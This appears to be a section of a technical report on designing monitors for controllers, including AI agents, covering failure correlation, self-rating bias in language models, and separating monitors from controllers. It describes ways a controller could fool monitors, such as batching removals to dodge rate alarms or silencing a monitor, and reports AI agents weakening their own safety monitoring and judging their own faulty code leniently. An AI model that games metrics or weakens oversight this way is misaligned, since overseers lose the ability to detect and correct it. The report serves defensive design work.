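Suppose a controller and its monitor each fail on one occasion in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on one occasion in a million. But some occasions are harder for both. Suppose all the failures come from the hardest 1% of occasions, on which each component independently fails 10% of the time. Each still fails on one occasion in 1,000 overall, but both fail together on 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times as often as one in a million.

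Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula:

P(both fail) = P(one fails) × P(the other fails) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the occasions that are hard for one component tend to be hard for the other too. A team can estimate the two failure rates by testing each component separately, but it can't estimate the covariance that way.

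Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this when one component is simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning that it will never violate the critical safety requirements. Their model was the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of software. The other is much simpler and doesn't depend on software to work. The argument has four steps:

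1. The reactor is unprotected only if both systems fail on the same occasion.
2. A perfect system never fails, so this can happen only if the simple system is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does.
4. The simple system either has a fault or doesn't, whatever happens on a particular occasion. Knowing that it has one therefore doesn't change the probability that the complex system fails this time.

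The fourth step justifies a multiplication:

P(both fail) ≤ P(complex system fails) × P(simple system is imperfect)

If these probabilities are one in 1,000 and one in 100, both systems fail together on at most one occasion in 100,000. The second number is the probability that the simple system contains any relevant fault, not the rate at which it fails. Evidence for it comes from proofs and close inspection as well as tests, and a single failure in testing would show that the system has such a fault.

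The same reasoning applies to a complex controller with a simple monitor, but the bound needs an extra term for anything they share. Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious allowance for causes common to two systems. If the controller fails on one occasion in 1,000 and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 0.000001 + 0.00001 = 0.000011. Making the monitor ten times less likely to be imperfect would lower the bound by only 8%, while removing a shared sensor could lower it far more.

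The probabilities are also partly matters of judgement. An assessor who sees the controller fail may start to doubt the requirements that both components were built to meet. The assessor's beliefs about the two components can therefore depend on each other even when the events themselves don't. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, addresses this problem.

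A monitor can apply its rule correctly and still cause problems if the rule is bad. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

This result is useful for monitors that a team can prove correct, such as one that checks that no more than three servers are out of service. It doesn't help when the monitor is a language model acting as a judge, because nobody could plausibly claim that such a judge is perfect. If the monitor is certain to be imperfect, the bound is just the controller's own failure rate.

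### Monitors built from similar models

Several experiments suggest that different language models make many of the same mistakes, so using a second model as the monitor, or having one write the monitor's code, may provide less independence than a team hopes.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A controller and monitor written from the same vague specification could therefore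 share a misreading, even if different models wrote them.

Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority vote. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested such voting with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected from independent failures, but less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

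Different models also often make the same mistakes when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. Having the same developer was associated with only two to seven percentage points more agreement, so using a monitor from another company would probably remove only a small part of the overlap. More accurate models had more errors in common, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

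Adding more models may not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the majority vote was often wrong even then.

None of these experiments had one model monitor another's decisions, so they show that there is a risk but not how large it is. They do suggest that clarifying the specification and adding a simple written rule should come before adding a third or fourth model.

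### Do models go easy on their own actions?

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models rate an action differently when they have just taken it. In some tests, a model wrote a code change and rated it in the same reply or in answer to a follow-up question. In others, the researchers put the change into a new conversation and asked for a rating.

They measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct change got a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one:

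| Where the model rated its own code | Probability of rating the correct change higher |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 99% |
| Follow-up question | 92% |
| Same reply | 89% |

The bias mainly raised the ratings of faulty code, which is where a monitor most needs to be strict. In one test, instructions hidden in the code had led models to write insecure changes, and self-rating made approval of those changes five times as likely. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked in a new conversation, but 0 when asked in a follow-up. Giving a model more room to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias.

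A team could easily miss this problem. When a model rated code that another model had written, it scored 99% in all these formats. A test on a fixed set of examples would therefore make a self-monitor look much better than it is in use.

This bias is different from self-preference, a model's supposed tendency to choose its own answers over other models'. The evidence for self-preference is weaker than it once seemed. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model unable to solve a problem may also be bad at judging answers to it. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the judge still chose it. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined lost statistical significance.

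In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided clues from writing style by having ten models choose story elements from a fixed list and then rate each other's choices. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and excluded two models that barely distinguished between them, giving at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. But when choices were labelled, the models rated "your own selection" about 4.9 on a seven-point scale and another model's about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them.

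Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who wrote the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. This is closer to Chae and colleagues' result than it seems, since their gap is only about 7% of their scale. A label seems to have a small effect, but having a model judge an action in the conversation that produced it can have a much larger one.

The best remedy is to have the monitor judge each action in a new conversation, without telling it who proposed the action, and to test it on actions the controller has actually produced. The monitor can avoid this bias even if it is the same model as the controller, although a different model may share fewer of the controller's mistakes.

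But a new conversation can't supply missing evidence. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran an agent that repeatedly changed a product and judged whether each change had improved it. Simulated users, which the agent couldn't reach, provided the real measure of improvement. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought none or made things worse.

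A stricter judge that read the full product text and every change did little better. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the product worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. When success was visible in the product itself, the same judge stopped accepting false improvements. This was a small pilot with one agent, but the pattern makes sense because a monitor that reads only the controller's account can't detect what that account leaves out. A better source of data may therefore help more than a better judge.

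### Controllers tuned to the metrics

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people or software optimize for it. All the signals in this report have this weakness. In the ten-minute server log, the controller could wait until 5:30 and then remove B, C, D and E in one decision. The log would then contain seven decisions instead of ten, with two in the last minute instead of five, so neither rate alarm would fire even though four servers would go out of service at once.

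| Metric | How the score could improve without better decisions | A check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rate | Combine several removals into one decision | Count the servers affected |
| Dwell time | Delay a switch that the situation requires | Time each response from an independent record of the failure |
| Size limits | Split a large transfer into several small ones | Add up the transfers to each recipient |
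| Action coverage | Log many trivial actions | Calculate coverage for each type of action |
| Share of decisions with a rationale | Attach the same stock reason to each one | Compare the reason with the readings |

These examples are arguments about what could happen. There appear to be no published tests of a controller that developers trained or tuned against these metrics.

Researchers have seen the same general problem in other systems. Park and Choi cite 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents were better at raising a flawed score but did worse at the real task. *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (Alzahrani, 2026) reports such gaming in a simulated investment system when the evaluator scored only financial returns. The closest case for a decision metric comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained AI agents to avoid loops. Loops became much rarer, but one model's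 success rate barely changed, so the loop count alone would have overstated the improvement.

Tuning can hide problems from the monitor even if the controller doesn't learn anything. If engineers try 20 settings and keep the one with the fewest alarms, they may pick the one that hides problems best. A team can guard against this by pairing metrics that are hard to improve together, such as the number of decisions and the delay before each necessary one. It can also keep some checks out of tuning and use them only to evaluate the result.

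### Monitors that the controller can change

A monitor isn't independent if the controller can change its rules, filter its data, stop it or silence its alarms. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its AI agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

A controller can also silence a monitor without tampering with it, if the design makes this possible. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two of its four engines on a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two computers could control the movement of fuel between tanks, and the system put the one it rated healthier in charge. A fault kept that computer's commands from reaching the pumps, so the tanks feeding the two engines ran dry while other tanks held plenty of fuel.

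A separate component monitored the fuel levels and could generate a warning. But the warning computer ignored that warning unless both fuel computers had failed, and their own status indicated that they hadn't. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam. The investigators recommended that the separate component always be able to trigger the warning.

The remedy is to put the monitor's rules, data and alarms under an account that the controller can't use. In Alzahrani's design, a language model may propose changes to a team of agents, but it can't edit the rules for authorization, approving changes or undoing them. Updates to the monitor's software need the same separation, because a controller that can install them can change the monitor's rules.

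*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a less strict version in which automatic adjustments can tighten restrictions but never relax them. A controller could lower its own limit from three servers to two, but only a person could raise it again. The paper reports no experiments. An attacker or a run of false alarms could tighten the limits until the controller can do nothing, so someone has to be available to loosen them.

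Teams should also test the separation, because a permission that someone adds for convenience can undo it without anyone noticing. Park and Choi checked at the start of every run that their agent couldn't reach the simulated users, and searched for leaks in every cycle.

### Monitors that stop silently

A monitor that has crashed reports nothing, and so does one that has found no violations. The monitor therefore needs a heartbeat, just as the controller does. It sends a short message at regular intervals, and a component on a different machine raises an alarm when the messages stop.

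The team has to decide how many missing messages should trigger the alarm. Suppose the monitor sends one every ten seconds, and the network loses 1% of them at random:

| Missing messages in a row before the alarm | Approximate detection time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 86 a day |
| 2 | 20 seconds | 6 a week |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 1 every four months |

Waiting for three messages adds a 20-second delay and removes nearly all the false alarms. If the network loses messages in bursts, more false alarms will remain.

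A monitor's heartbeat proves only that the code that sends it is running. The monitor may have stopped receiving events or failed to load its rules. Each heartbeat should therefore include the time of the latest event the monitor has checked and the total number it has checked. If the controller's own heartbeat shows activity but the monitor's count isn't rising, events are getting lost.

A stronger test is to send the monitor a harmless, clearly marked violation every few minutes and confirm that the alarm arrives. This tests the whole path from event to alert. But the mark must not reach the code that checks for violations, or the monitor might detect the mark instead of the violation.

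The component that listens for heartbeats can fail too, so it should be very simple, and the monitor can watch it in return. Both can still stop together, for example if they share a power supply, so each should have its own.

### Why self-monitoring is still useful

Self-monitoring is fast because a check inside the controller can stop a bad removal before any command leaves the program, while an outside monitor has to wait for data to arrive. Khullar and colleagues note that it can also save computation, because an AI agent's monitor that continues the same conversation can reuse computation the agent has already done. Using a new conversation removes the bias but loses some of that saving.

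The controller can also use data that an outside monitor lacks, such as readings it never logged, options it rejected and actions it is about to take. More data can mean fewer false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby think this may be why the A340's designers gave priority to the fuel computers, which had more sensor data and could judge the fuel levels more accurately than the separate monitor.

Self-monitoring can be enough when the evidence is complete and hard to misread. An AI agent that runs a fixed set of tests on its code can reliably report whether they passed, provided it can't edit the tests. Even then, an outside program should repeat the tests if a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

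### Combining inside and outside monitors

Inside and outside monitors suit different jobs. In the server example, an inside monitor could check before each removal that the readings are recent, the reason matches them and no more than two servers are already out. An outside monitor could use the network's own record to enforce the limit of three, and compare that record with the log. It wouldn't need to check the controller's reasons for removing a server, so it could be simple enough to prove correct.

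In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby recommends this kind of outside monitor for aircraft and cars. It would check high-level safety requirements, such as keeping clear of obstacles, instead of each component's detailed requirements. It might use the same sensors as the controller but interpret their data separately and more simply. Sharing sensors is cheaper than adding a second set, but it gives no protection if a shared sensor fails.

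Rushby argues that such monitors would surely have prevented several fatal crashes, including the Uber crash in Tempe. That claim is too confident without a test. Uber had delayed emergency braking because of false alarms, which Rushby also considers dangerous, and a simple obstacle monitor might have raised them too.

An alarm from either monitor should count, and neither monitor should be able to cancel the other's alarm. Suppose the inside monitor detects 90% of bad decisions and the outside one detects 80%. Together they detect 98% if their misses are independent, but only 90% if the outside monitor catches nothing new. Planting faults and recording which monitor catches each one would show where in that range the pair falls. False alarms can also add up, so if each monitor wrongly flags 1% of acceptable decisions, the pair wrongly flags up to 2%.

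The team can give the inside and outside monitors different powers. The inside monitor can delay or block an action on weak evidence, since the controller can quickly gather more data and try again. The outside monitor can switch to the fallback, but only for clear breaches of a few simple rules. When the outside monitor flags a decision that the inside monitor approved, the system should save the data from both, because the disagreement may reveal a hidden fault in the controller.
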